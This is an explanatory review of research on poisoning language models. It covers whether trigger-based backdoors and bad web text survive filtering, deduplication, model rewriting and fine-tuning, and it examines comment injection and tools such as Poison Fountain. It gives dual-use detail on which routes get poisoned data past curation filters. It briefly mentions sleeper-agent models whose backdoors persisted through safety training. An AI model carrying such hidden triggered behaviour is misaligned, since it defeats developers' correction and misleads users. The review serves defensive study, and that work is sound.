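# Whether backdoors in language models survive data filtering, deduplication and preference fine-tuning

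## Triggers, poisoned data and the stages that might remove them

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that the model shows only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, a string of characters, a topic or a situation. The triggered behaviour, called the payload, might be writing insecure code, producing gibberish or, in the harmless example below, switching to another language.

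Someone who controls the training procedure can build a backdoor in directly, which *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) calls model poisoning. Someone who controls only some of the training data can still create a backdoor through data poisoning, which means placing examples in the data to instil an unwanted behaviour. These are called poisoned examples. Data poisoning is older than today's large language models. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack of any kind to 2006 and the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017, when researchers trained an image classifier to misread any picture that carried a small added mark.

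The problem is larger for language models because developers train them on more text than anyone can read, much of it from web pages written by strangers. Developers filter this text and remove duplicates before training, then train the model further on cleaner data over several rounds. Any of these stages might remove a backdoor, but whether one does has to be tested, and the answer varies with the stage and the behaviour the backdoor triggers.

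### A model that switches to German

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) resumed training a Pythia model from a saved version and mixed poisoned examples into the data. Pythia is a family of open models released with saved versions from the middle of training, and the one they used has 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). The poisoned model continues an English text in English, but switches to German if the text contains the trigger.

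They chose this language-switching payload because it is easy to check which language a text is in, and greater capability alone does not raise a model's score. Researchers can also see the switch during pretraining. They can recognise a backdoor that makes a model comply with dangerous requests only after safety training, because a model fresh from pretraining continues harmful text anyway.

Three numbers describe the result. The attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the payload appears, here the share of texts containing the trigger that the model continues in German. Clean accuracy is the share of texts without the trigger that the model continues in English. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of texts containing a string similar but not identical to the trigger that the model continues in English. All three range from 0 to 1, and a high value on any of them means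 that the backdoor works as its maker intended.

A model that switched to German at any odd string would have a perfect attack success rate, but its users would soon complain, so it also matters how the model responds to strings that only resemble the trigger. In one set of runs, Souly and colleagues found that poisoning left clean accuracy unchanged but somewhat lowered near-trigger accuracy. When they continued training on clean data, near-trigger accuracy quickly rose back to almost 1, while the attack success rate fell only slowly. In those runs, clean training repaired the side effect, which a tester might have noticed, faster than it weakened the backdoor.

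Fendley and colleagues give the attack success rate a general form that also fits payloads which come in degrees. Slightly simplified, it reads

ASR = (1/n) · Σ F(M(T(xᵢ)))

where x₁ to xₙ are the test inputs, T adds the trigger, M is the model, and F scores each output from 0 (no payload) to 1 (full payload). For the German switch F is simply 0 or 1. For hostility or political slant it can take values in between, and then an average of 0.5 is ambiguous: half the answers may show the payload fully, or all of them may show it by half.

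### How developers make a language model

Most companies do not publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data and code for every stage of training its Olmo 3 family of models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

The first stage, data collection, is the most open to outsiders because anyone can put text on the web. The largest source for Olmo 3 was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which supplied 252.6 billion documents. The team added academic papers, code from GitHub, mathematical pages and Wikipedia.

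Ettinger and colleagues then turned the raw data into a training set with a curation pipeline of text extraction, filters and deduplication. Software stripped each page down to its text. Simple rules discarded documents that came from blocklisted addresses, were too short or too long, or were full of symbols, repetition or spam phrases, and a small classifier kept only English. After these steps, 38.8 billion documents remained. Deduplication removed exact copies, then near copies, then long passages that recurred across documents, which left 9.7 billion. Finally, the team scored documents for quality, dropped low-scoring ones and repeated some of the best up to seven times. These steps were designed to produce better training text, so a poisoned example drops out only if it resembles the junk that the rules target or duplicates something else.

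In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across the whole curated dataset, which for Olmo 3 was up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The model gets nearly all its knowledge of language and facts from this stage. Olmo 3 then went through a shorter stage, called midtraining, on 100 billion tokens with a larger share of mathematics, code, and questions with answers. Other models had written much of this data. A further stage trained it on long documents. The result is a base model, which can continue text but is not yet an assistant.

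In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model trains further on pairs of a prompt and a good response, still learning by predicting the next token (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.3 million such examples for one of the smaller Olmo 3 models. Some of the prompts came from logs of real users' chats, and other companies' models wrote many of the responses.

Preference fine-tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer marked as better. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model on people's preferences, then adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores from the reward model. The other common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the pairs without a reward model. People don't have to mark the pairs. For the version of Olmo 3 that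 reasons before answering, Ettinger and colleagues took the better answer from a large model and the worse one from a much smaller model, for 200,000 prompts.

The last stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model writes its own answers, and a program rewards those that pass a fixed check, such as matching the known solution to a math problem or passing a set of tests for code. Olmo 3 used roughly 100,000 prompts at this stage, including some chat tasks that another model judged because they have no mechanical check. The prompts and reference solutions still come from outside, but the model no longer imitates outside text.

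*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes pretraining, which anyone on the web can reach, from the later stages, which require access to some part of the developer's pipeline. The distinction seems right as a rule, but it is not perfectly sharp, because chat logs contain whatever users typed, contractors often supply fine-tuning data, and NIST notes that RLHF may draw on large numbers of human participants. Souly and colleagues write that there has been less study of how practical an attack through contractors would be.

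### Four questions that are easy to run together

A report that someone has "poisoned a model" can rest on very different kinds of evidence. At least four things are involved, and a result on one does not settle the others.

Many experiments don't test whether poisoned data survives curation, because the researchers add poisoned examples to a training set that is already finished. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that text on a web page passes through crawling, extraction and filtering into the final corpus, and measures the effect on models in separate experiments. The model experiments tested a general preference for one company over another, with no trigger, so they concern poisoned data and not backdoors in the strict sense.

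To test whether poisoned documents that survive filtering and deduplication teach a model the behaviour, researchers control the training set and vary the amount of poison. In the best-known finding, Souly and colleagues showed that 250 poisoned documents were enough across models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The finding doesn't show how many documents someone would have to publish for 250 to reach the training set.

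Fendley and colleagues define a backdoor's persistence as its attack success rate after the model has gone through later clean training. Of the 65 papers in their review, 23 dealt with persistence through further fine-tuning. A low rate can mean that the backdoor was removed and does not return under the tests applied, or that it was only suppressed and further training can bring it back. One measurement straight after fine-tuning cannot distinguish between the two. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that alignment training suppressed backdoors from the SFT stage, deactivating them without eliminating them. In the sleeper agent models, which Anthropic researchers deliberately gave backdoors, the behaviour continued to appear after safety training.

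A backdoor that gets past every earlier obstacle can still fail if someone finds the poisoned examples or catches the model misbehaving. In principle, poisoned data can also go unnoticed and have no effect.

### Poison count and poisoning rate

The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned examples in the training set. The poisoning rate is their share of the set, which is ambiguous unless the unit is stated. For example, Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up 0.067% of the documents in the pool from which Ettinger and colleagues drew their pretraining data, but only about 0.04% of its tokens. Document and token rates for poisoned data likewise differ when the poisoned documents are longer or shorter than average. For preference data, the natural unit is the pair.

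Two ways of changing a dataset show why the count and the rate need separate names. Dilution adds clean data. Subsampling keeps a random part of what is there. Take an invented set of one million documents, 250 of them poisoned:

| | Documents | Poison count | Poisoning rate (documents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 1,000,000 | 250 | 0.025% |
| Dilution: add 9 million clean documents | 10,000,000 | 250 | 0.0025% |
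| Subsampling: keep a random tenth | 100,000 | about 25 | about 0.025% |

Diluting a dataset with clean data lowers the share of poisoned examples but not their number, so it should help only if the share determines whether a model learns the backdoor. If the number matters instead, training on a random subset should help, because it removes poisoned examples while leaving their share about the same. An experiment that varies the dataset's size but keeps the poisoned share fixed cannot show what dilution would do.

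Filtering differs from both because it does not choose documents at random. A filter that discarded half the clean documents and no poisoned ones would leave all 250 poisoned documents and double the poisoning rate.

### Why benchmark scores miss a backdoor

Souly and colleagues ran eight standard tests of language and reasoning on a clean Pythia model and on a version trained on five batches of poisoned data near the end of a run of about 143,000 batches. The largest difference between the two was one percentage point, on a logic test. That is smaller than the 1.5-point gap between the score they measured for the clean model on that test and its published score.

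A benchmark score is an average over questions whose writers did not know the trigger, so it measures the model's untriggered behaviour, which a successful backdoor leaves unchanged. Even if the trigger appeared by chance in one question out of 10,000 and always caused a wrong answer, accuracy would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points. In its definition of a trojan, another word for a backdoor, NIST states that the trigger must be rare in normal use for the attack to work.

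Standard evaluations can often detect poisoning that has no trigger. NIST observes that attacks that degrade a model's overall performance usually show up in ordinary performance figures. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, likewise consider a general political bias relatively easy to detect in standard evaluations. Catching that kind of poisoning is therefore weak evidence that the same evaluations would catch a backdoor.

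### Searching the data and searching the model

Defenders can look for poisoned examples before training, which Banerjee and Aarne call data auditing, or for the backdoor afterwards, which they call model auditing. Each finds something that the other may miss. Finding a poisoned document in the training set does not prove that the model learned anything from it. If a model misbehaves on a trigger, it certainly learned something, but defenders still have to trace the documents responsible.

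NIST reports that methods for cleaning training data work better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of it. When the fraction is tiny, reading a random sample is unlikely to turn up any poisoned documents. If 250 poisoned documents were among the 3.87 billion in Olmo 3's final pretraining mix, a team that read a million documents at random would have about a 6% chance of finding even one.

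Searching the model for a backdoor avoids that problem but has others. Testers can probe the model's outputs, try to reconstruct the trigger, or inspect the network's internal activity. According to NIST, most such methods were designed for image classifiers with a fixed visual trigger and would be less reliable against triggers that depend on meaning. One approach trains a classifier to recognise backdoored models, but it needs thousands of example models to learn from, which is demanding even when the models are small. NIST also cites a theoretical result that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

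## Web comments traced through an open pretraining pipeline

Outsiders who can't access a developer's training set can still post comments on web pages that the developer later collects. Graf and colleagues estimated how often poisoned text in such comments would reach a pretraining corpus. They replaced the comments in their own copies of archived Common Crawl pages with poisoned text, so nothing was posted on live sites. They then ran the copies through the filters of Dolma 3, the public data pipeline behind Olmo 3. The estimate did not involve training a model or testing a trigger, so it applies to poisoned text in general, not to backdoors specifically.

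They break the chance of inclusion into three factors:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

A page is injectable if an outsider can place text on it. The text is captured if it remains after software converts the page to plain text, and it is not filtered if the page then passes every remaining filter. The share of pages that meet each condition is calculated only among pages that met the previous one, so multiplying the three shares gives the probability that a randomly chosen crawled page meets all three conditions.

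For the first factor, Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. Applied to 100,000 crawled pages, their rates work out as follows:

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The inserted text survives extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 704 |
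| The page passes the language filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them, and the whole chain lets through 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but multiplying the rates for the separate steps gives 0.13%. At that rate, the 250 documents that were enough for a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues correspond to about 190,000 crawled pages, most of which have no comment section.

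### Text extraction

A crawler saves a page as HTML, which mixes the article with menus, scripts and layout code. Graf and colleagues and the Olmo 3 team both extracted the text with Resiliparse's *HTML2Text*. According to its manual, the tool uses fixed rules to remove navigation blocks, sidebars, footers, some advertisements and elements that readers cannot see. The rules depend on where a passage is in the page, not on whether it is true or who wrote it. Comments are usually ordinary text in the saved HTML, and nearly three quarters of the inserted ones remained after extraction.

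### Rules and language identification

Ettinger and colleagues report that length limits removed 40% of all documents in the original Olmo 3 run, more than any other rule-based filter. Rules against too many symbols or too few letters removed another 22%, rules against internal repetition 12.5%, and the blocklist of web addresses less than 1%. Some rules work on single lines, deleting shop boilerplate such as "items in cart", and remove the document only if nothing is left. Another rule drops a document with fewer than five sentences, or one in which at least a fifth of the sentences look suspicious, for example because most words are capitalised.

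The language filter then keeps a page if the estimated probability that its text is English exceeds 0.65. Graf and colleagues also include in this step a rule that the page must contain at least two very common English words.

How many pages a filter removes depends on which filters ran before it, so the 40.4% pass rate for language can't be compared directly with Olmo 3, where the English filter removed only 2.4% of the original pool. The rules and the language filter together passed 11.6% of the pages with inserted text and about 15% of all pages in the Olmo 3 run, so pages with poisoned comments passed only slightly less often than web pages in general.

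### The quality classifier

For the last filter, Ettinger and colleagues trained a fastText classifier, a small, fast model that averages numerical representations of a document's words and computes a score from the average. Their positive examples came from four collections of explanations, instructions and chat conversations, and their negative examples came from ordinary web text. A high score therefore means that a page resembles the positive examples more than the negative ones, and a false statement in clear prose can score as well as a true one.

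The cut-off varied by subject because a separate classifier sorted pages into 24 topics, and the Olmo 3 pipeline dropped the lowest-scoring 40% within each. An average page had a 60% chance of being kept, compared with 47.1% for pages with inserted text.

The filters rejected 94.5% of the poisoned pages that reached them, but they still rejected 92.8% when Graf and colleagues left the natural comments in place. They would have removed most of the poisoned pages anyway, for reasons unrelated to the poison. In the worked example, 176 pages with natural comments would survive, compared with 134 with poisoned ones. Graf and colleagues treat this as no significant effect. The reduction is about a quarter, which is far too small to count as a defence.

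Inserted comments can pass the filters because the filters score whole documents. The inserted texts averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, while the average web document in the Olmo 3 pool has about 840 tokens. A comment of that length contributes about 6% of the words that the classifier averages, so the score mostly reflects the article above it, and a comment under a good article is kept.

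Such filters keep or discard whole pages, which is a known weakness even when nobody is attacking them. If a page contains one noisy paragraph, the filter either discards the useful text along with it or keeps the noise. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a study of data quality that did not involve poisoning, used a language model to label 5,000 pages as worth keeping or not. Of the pages that common filter rules discarded, the model labelled between 31% and 65% as worth keeping, depending on the rule.

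### How much of the corpus 0.13% would be

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. But the 0.13% is a share of pages before filtering, and the 0.067% is a share of documents after it. Filters discard most clean pages too, so the poisoned share of what remains would be larger than 0.13%.

The Olmo 3 rates give a rough estimate of the poisoning rate. If 15% of pages pass the rules and the language filter, and 60% of those pass the quality cut, about 9,000 of the 100,000 pages survive, ignoring duplicates. The 134 poisoned pages among them would be about 1.5% of documents. The share of tokens would be far lower, because the poison is a small part of each page. The estimate assumes that somebody placed text on every page with a comment section, so it is better read as an upper bound than a forecast.

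### Why advertisements did not get through

Advertising networks also put outsiders' text on web pages, and on a larger scale than most comment sections. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. An advertisement loads only when a visitor's browser runs the page's code and triggers an auction for the space, and Common Crawl saves pages without running that code.

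They then reloaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most slots now filled, but in 76% of them the content sat in a frame from another site, which browser security rules keep separate from the host page's text. Another 5.6% contained text, which was either topic links that Google generates when no advertiser has bought the slot, or stray program code.

Advertisements thus drop out at extraction, before any quality filter runs. This protection for training data is a side effect of how the advertising business isolates its content. The finding covers only automated advertising, because Graf and colleagues left out sponsored articles and other placements that a publisher approves individually.

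### Rewriting documents with a model

Some developers filter web text and then also have a language model rephrase it into cleaner prose. To test how this affects poisoned documents, Graf and colleagues took 257 to 310 of them for each of four types of poison, all of which had passed the quality filter. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase the documents paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

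| Type of poison | What they looked for after rewriting | Share preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repetition of earlier text after a trigger | word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | the trigger | 6.7% |
| False claims that one company or product is better than another (no trigger) | the claim | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing a passage replaces its wording but keeps its meaning. It therefore removes poison made of odd strings, which have almost no meaning to keep, but preserves false claims written in fluent English. In the worked example, rewriting the 134 surviving pages would leave about 88 with their false claim and about 9 with the trigger for harmful answers.

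The content of the harmful answers survived rewriting in 70% of documents, although the trigger rarely did. Rewriting therefore broke the association between trigger and payload that a backdoor needs, but left harmful text in the data without a trigger. The test used unnatural strings as triggers, so the low survival rates provide little evidence about whether topics or situations used as triggers would survive.

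Rewriting is likely to become more common for reasons unrelated to security. Yu and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model that extracts each page's main text and then keeps, edits, deletes or rewrites it. Language models trained on the result scored 3.8% to 4.7% higher, in relative terms, than those trained on the best competing data. Because the tool can delete single lines, it could in principle remove a bad comment and keep the article, which the Dolma 3 quality filter cannot do. However, it learned to rewrite from a model trained to stay faithful to the source page, so its rewrites would tend to preserve false claims as well as true ones.

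### Proposed defences

Graf and colleagues propose three changes to the pipeline, none of which they tested.

Comment-aware extraction would remove comments before the other filters run, or put them through stricter filters of their own. This is the most direct of the proposals, since comments that are never captured have no chance of inclusion. It also looks easy to implement. The reference page for Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* lists a setting for whether comment sections count as main content, and another extractor, Trafilatura, has a switch for including or excluding them. However, removing comments would also remove useful discussion, and a switch helps only where the software recognises the comment section.

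Provenance-aware filtering would flag or down-weight pages that accept comments without a login. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429 (23%) accepted them without a login. Most comments on these pages are presumably harmless, so this approach would penalise many ordinary blogs.

The remaining proposal compares snapshots of the same page from different crawls and treats newly added user text as higher risk. This would also flag any active discussion. The comparison would have to run before deduplication, which in Olmo 3 keeps only the most recent of several near-identical versions.

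Site owners could act too, by requiring accounts, limiting how fast anyone can post, or moderating repetitive comments. WordPress, a publishing system for blogs and other sites, runs 85% of the pages with comments, so a change to its defaults could affect many of them at once.

### One pipeline and simulated insertion

The 0.13% is an estimate for Dolma 3, and the figure could be very different for another pipeline. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same pages through three extraction tools and then applied identical filters. Of the pages that survived under at least one tool, 61% survived under only one. A poisoned page that gets into one corpus may well be filtered out of another built with the same filters but a different extractor. Li and colleagues recommend combining the pages that survive under any of the tools, which yielded up to 71% more text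 but would also admit a poisoned page that survived under just one.

Quality cut-offs differ even more. The standard setting in Li and colleagues' pipeline kept roughly the top 11% of pages by score, while Olmo 3 kept 60%. A stricter cut-off would probably reduce the inclusion rate to well below 0.13%, but it would not necessarily reduce the poisoned share of the finished corpus.

The first factor is probably too high because insertion was simulated. The 3.4% includes all pages with comments, whether or not a stranger could add one. If strangers could comment only on the 23% of these pages that need no login, and those pages passed the filters at the usual rate, the 134 surviving pages would fall to about 30. Many sites also block automated posts or delete spam, which an archived page doesn't show. Graf and colleagues did test one step on blog software they ran themselves, without a moderator,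 and the comments they posted appeared in the extracted text.

Deduplication also makes the estimate less reliable. Removing duplicate documents made no difference in the simulation, but the sample came from a single crawl. Olmo 3 drew on 104 crawls, in which the same pages recur, so deduplication had far more to remove. However, Olmo 3 also repeats high-scoring pages, so a model could be trained on a poisoned comment under an excellent article more than once. Common Crawl is also a stand-in for the private crawlers of the large AI companies, which may visit different pages and apply filters that outsiders cannot inspect.

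## Deployed poisoning tools tested against filters and deduplication

Graf and colleagues kept their poisoned comments on their own computers, but other people already use tools that serve bad text to AI crawlers on the live web, often in protest at how companies collect training data. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the output of three such tools through the curation pipelines of three public collections of web text (FineWeb, C4 and DCLM) and of StarCoder2, an open code model. The output contains errors or nonsense but no trigger, so these results concern bad training data in general. The paper also includes a smaller test of three published sets of poisoned examples that do create backdoors.

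Poison Fountain is a web service that generates a new piece of faulty text or code for each request, and website owners who support the project redirect crawlers to it. Its makers say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). The other two tools, Nepenthes and Iocaine, are tarpits, which waste a crawler's time by trapping it in an endless maze of generated pages. Nepenthes fills its pages with text from a Markov chain, which picks each word based on the words that tend to follow the previous ones, so single phrases sound plausible but the page as a whole makes no sense. Iocaine's pages contain titles and links but no article.

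In August 2026 Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, of which 968 were text and 1,003 were code. They set aside the remaining 29 as mixed or unreadable. They also generated 2,000 Iocaine pages and 4,000 Nepenthes pages on their own machines.

Three annotators then read 322 of the Poison Fountain documents and looked for false statements, broken logic, calls to nonexistent functions, and misuse of real ones. They found at least one defect in 66.5% of the code and 69.6% of the text. They agreed closely with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

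### Survival beside ordinary data

Curation pipelines discard most web text, so the survival rate of poisoned text means little without a baseline. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran 1,904 raw Common Crawl pages and 2,000 raw GitHub source files through the same steps, along with some text that earlier curation had already accepted.

| Share of documents that survive | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
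|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, trained on books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, trained on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Raw Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Documents already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The result for code is the clearest. The StarCoder2 pipeline kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain code and 95.0% of raw GitHub code, a difference that could be chance with samples of this size. Of the audited code, 66.5% was defective before curation and 65.2% afterwards. The pipeline checks the layout of a file and whether it nearly duplicates another, but not whether the program does what it should. The layout checks had little to reject, since 99.7% of the Poison Fountain code was syntactically valid. The survival rate applies only if somebody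 puts the poisoned code into a public repository, because StarCoder2 takes its code from public repositories and Poison Fountain serves web crawlers.

Poison Fountain text survived FineWeb much less often than ordinary English pages from the raw crawl, and survived C4 slightly more often. Of the raw pages that passed the language filter, 33.2% survived FineWeb and 46.8% survived C4. Poison Fountain text survived both pipelines more often than raw pages overall, but that comparison makes the filters look less effective on text than they are, because only 28.1% of the raw pages were in English and the pipelines discard other languages.

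The DCLM figures are inconclusive because that pipeline rejected almost everything, including 98.8% of documents that FineWeb had already accepted, and because 0.1% of 968 texts is only one document.

The filters removed most of the tarpit pages. FineWeb's text extractor found no main text in 1,999 of the 2,000 Iocaine pages. Almost all Nepenthes pages passed the basic rules on length, symbols and common words, because their Markov chain text reproduces the word statistics of real prose. A later quality step removed most of them.

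### Removed for format

One of the quality rules written for Gopher, an earlier language model, accounts for 97.2% of the removals of Poison Fountain text. The rule requires most words in a document to contain a letter. Most Poison Fountain text reads like technical documentation, which tends to contain many numbers and symbols. C4 does not apply the Gopher rules, which probably explains why about half of the text survived there.

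To test whether the rule was rejecting text for its errors or its genre, Zhang and colleagues ran 2,000 pieces of real documentation of similar length, from seven open-source projects, through the same pipelines. FineWeb kept 0.3% of the real documentation and 1.6% of the Poison Fountain text in that style. C4 kept about half of each. The rule rejects correct documentation at least as often as sabotaged documentation.

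FineWeb's filters kept 27 of the 158 audited texts, and 23 of those 27 (85.2%) were defective, compared with 69.6% before filtering. The increase may be due to chance because so few texts remained, but a filter that reacted to errors should have lowered the share of defective texts.

Classifiers trained to recognise good text did no better than the rules. When Zhang and colleagues applied DCLM's quality classifier directly, it scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain text above the cut-off, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. A second classifier, which rates how educational a page is, also gave Poison Fountain text a slightly higher average score than FineWeb documents (1.21 against 1.14). Most Poison Fountain text has the clear explanatory style that these classifiers favour.

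Checking the content itself could remedy this, but when Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same criteria as the human annotators, the best reached a kappa of only 0.57 with the human labels. One of the six, GPT-5.4-mini, found defects in 64.6% of documents, close to the human figure of 68.0%, but it often flagged different documents. Broken logic and misused functions were the hardest defects to spot, because finding them requires reading the whole document. The strongest models of late 2026, which were not tested, may well do better, but using one to read billions of documents would be expensive.

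### One page in a released dataset

These survival rates come from reconstructed pipelines, and real ones may behave differently. The finished FineWeb dataset can be used to check this, because it includes Common Crawl's monthly crawls up to June 2025 and anyone can search it. By then, Common Crawl had captured 53 pages from a Nepenthes maze that the tool's developer runs. Two of the crawls contained 36 of these captures, and Zhang and colleagues searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents that came from those two crawls.

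They found one maze page. Its timestamp matches the Common Crawl capture to the second, so it is certainly the same page. Finding one page is also about what the reconstruction predicts. In a separate test, the FineWeb steps kept 3.0% of archived pages from this maze, which would be 1.1 of 36 pages.

The page shows that a tool's output can get from a live site into a released training set, but it is very weak evidence of harm. It is incoherent text with no trigger, one document among hundreds of millions, and Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on tool output. The search could not have found output from Poison Fountain, which launched after the last crawl in the dataset. Common Crawl captured Poison Fountain's feed 14 times in the first half of 2026. Ten of those documents were code, and all ten passed the StarCoder2 steps.

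### Poisoned examples known to create backdoors

The test most relevant to backdoors used data from three earlier attacks that had each worked on a model: 445 film reviews for a backdoor in a text classifier, 180 code samples for one in a code-completion model, and 2,000 preference examples for one in a chat model trained with RLHF. Zhang and colleagues paired every poisoned example with its clean original, ran both through the same filters and compared how many of each passed.

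| Survival of poisoned minus clean examples, in percentage points | Separate filters, run in sequence | Complete pipelines |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −3.4 | 0.0 |
| Code completion | 0.0 | −3.3 to 0.0 |
| Preference data | +4.6 | −5.9 to +6.4 |

No difference in the table exceeds 6.4 points, and for the preference data the sign changes between pipelines. The 3.4-point loss among the film reviews came entirely from a perplexity filter, which rejects text that a small language model predicts poorly. None of the published pipelines in the test includes such a filter. The Gopher rules, run alone, kept poisoned code samples at a rate 8 to 10 points higher than clean ones, because the rules reject very short documents and the clean versions were shorter.

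The table gives differences between the two versions, so a pipeline that rejected nearly all of both would also score close to zero. This could easily happen with film reviews of a sentence or so, because the rules are designed for documents the length of a web page. Developers also don't normally run preference data through a web-text pipeline. The test is good evidence that these filters do not react to poison as such, but it doesn't measure how likely any of the three attacks would be to reach a real training set.

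### Exact and near duplicates

Whether deduplication helps against poisoning depends on what counts as a duplicate. It might be a better obstacle than filtering, because an attacker who wants many poisoned examples has a reason to repeat material.

Exact deduplication computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the full text, for each document and keeps one document per hash. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, Ettinger and colleagues removed 67% of the documents that reached this step. But changing one character produces a different hash. Exact deduplication therefore misses pages like the many that Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, which were identical except for a place name, a product or a date.

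To catch those, a pipeline needs a measure of how much two documents overlap. The usual one is the Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the sets of short word sequences in the two documents, |A ∩ B| is the number of sequences they share, and |A ∪ B| is the number that occur in either. For example, the sentences "The museum opens at ten on Saturday" and "The museum opens at ten on Sunday" each contain three five-word sequences. They share the first two and differ in the last, so there are four distinct sequences and J = 2/4 = 0.5. A one-word change lowers J far less in a long text. In the middle of a 400-word document, it alters 5 of 396 sequences, and J is 391/401, or about 0.98.

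Nobody can compute this for every pair among billions of documents, so pipelines estimate it with a method called MinHash. A hash function turns every five-word sequence in a document into a number, and the program keeps only the smallest. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, s. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, repeat this with 112 hash functions and sort the results into 14 groups of eight. They treat two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. The chance of that is

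P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which gives about 5% for a similarity of 0.5, 77% for 0.75 and more than 99.9% for 0.9. The museum sentences would probably both stay, while one of the two long documents would almost certainly go.

Olmo 3 adds a check of the true Jaccard similarity within each group of suspected duplicates. MinHash and that check removed 23% of the documents left after exact matching. Ettinger and colleagues then cut repeats of any passage of 500 bytes or more (very roughly 80 words) out of the documents containing them, which removed another 14% of the text.

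Because all of these methods keep at least one copy, deduplication can reduce the poison count to the number of distinct poisoned documents, but not to zero. The number of copies left also depends on how widely the pipeline searches for duplicates. Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated across all 96 crawls, which removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest ones. In the old crawl that they examined, the text that remained was worse than the text they had removed. They then switched to deduplicating each crawl separately, and models trained on the result scored higher. A page that stays online unchanged, poisoned or not, can therefore appear in FineWeb once for every crawl that captured it.

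### What deduplication did

Zhang and colleagues could measure the effect on tool output that Common Crawl had stored. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl made 704 captures from three sites: the Poison Fountain feed, the Nepenthes maze and a tarpit that a blogger had built independently.

The blogger's tarpit serves the same small pool of pages under many addresses, including one page under 13 addresses. Deduplication reduced its 179 captures to 55 distinct documents, a drop of 69%. The other two tools generate new text for each request or each address, and deduplication removed only 3% of their captures, from 525 to 509.

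Every defect that the annotators confirmed in Poison Fountain's output occurred exactly once in the 2,000 documents, so a developer who finds one invented function name cannot find the other documents by searching for it. The recurring material was ordinary, such as licence notices and real function names. Zhang and colleagues also tried to detect invented names in code by comparing names with a list drawn from real code, but this flagged 61.5% of the genuine names in a second sample. They had to trace the output through crawl records, which show each page's source site. They recommend that developers use public disclosures of sites that serve such output as a warning sign, since a list of sources works regardless of what the text contains.

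In the study of web comments, document-level deduplication had no effect on survival, probably because a shared comment adds little to the Jaccard similarity between two pages. If two unrelated 600-word articles carry the same 40-word comment, they share 36 of 1,236 distinct five-word sequences, a similarity of 0.03. The pipeline therefore correctly treats them as different documents. Graf and colleagues did not report a test of passage-level removal. Their comments averaged well under 500 bytes, the minimum length for that step in Olmo 3.

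### Counting repeated phrases

Removing duplicate documents is different from searching for short pieces of text that recur across otherwise dissimilar documents. Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence 61,036 times in C4, even though the dataset's makers had already deduplicated it.

A trigger also recurs across training examples, at least when it is a fixed word or phrase. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a defence on this observation in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*. They train a model on the suspect data, then count how often each word, phrase, sentence structure and writing style occurs. Anything in more than 0.5% of the training examples becomes a candidate trigger. In one set of film reviews, this cut 15,104 distinct words to 368.

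Most candidates are harmless words such as "the", so the next step tests each one. The program adds the candidate to examples that lack it. If at least 85% of them switch to one label, the program treats the candidate as a trigger and deletes every training example that contains it. It then trains a new model on the remaining examples.

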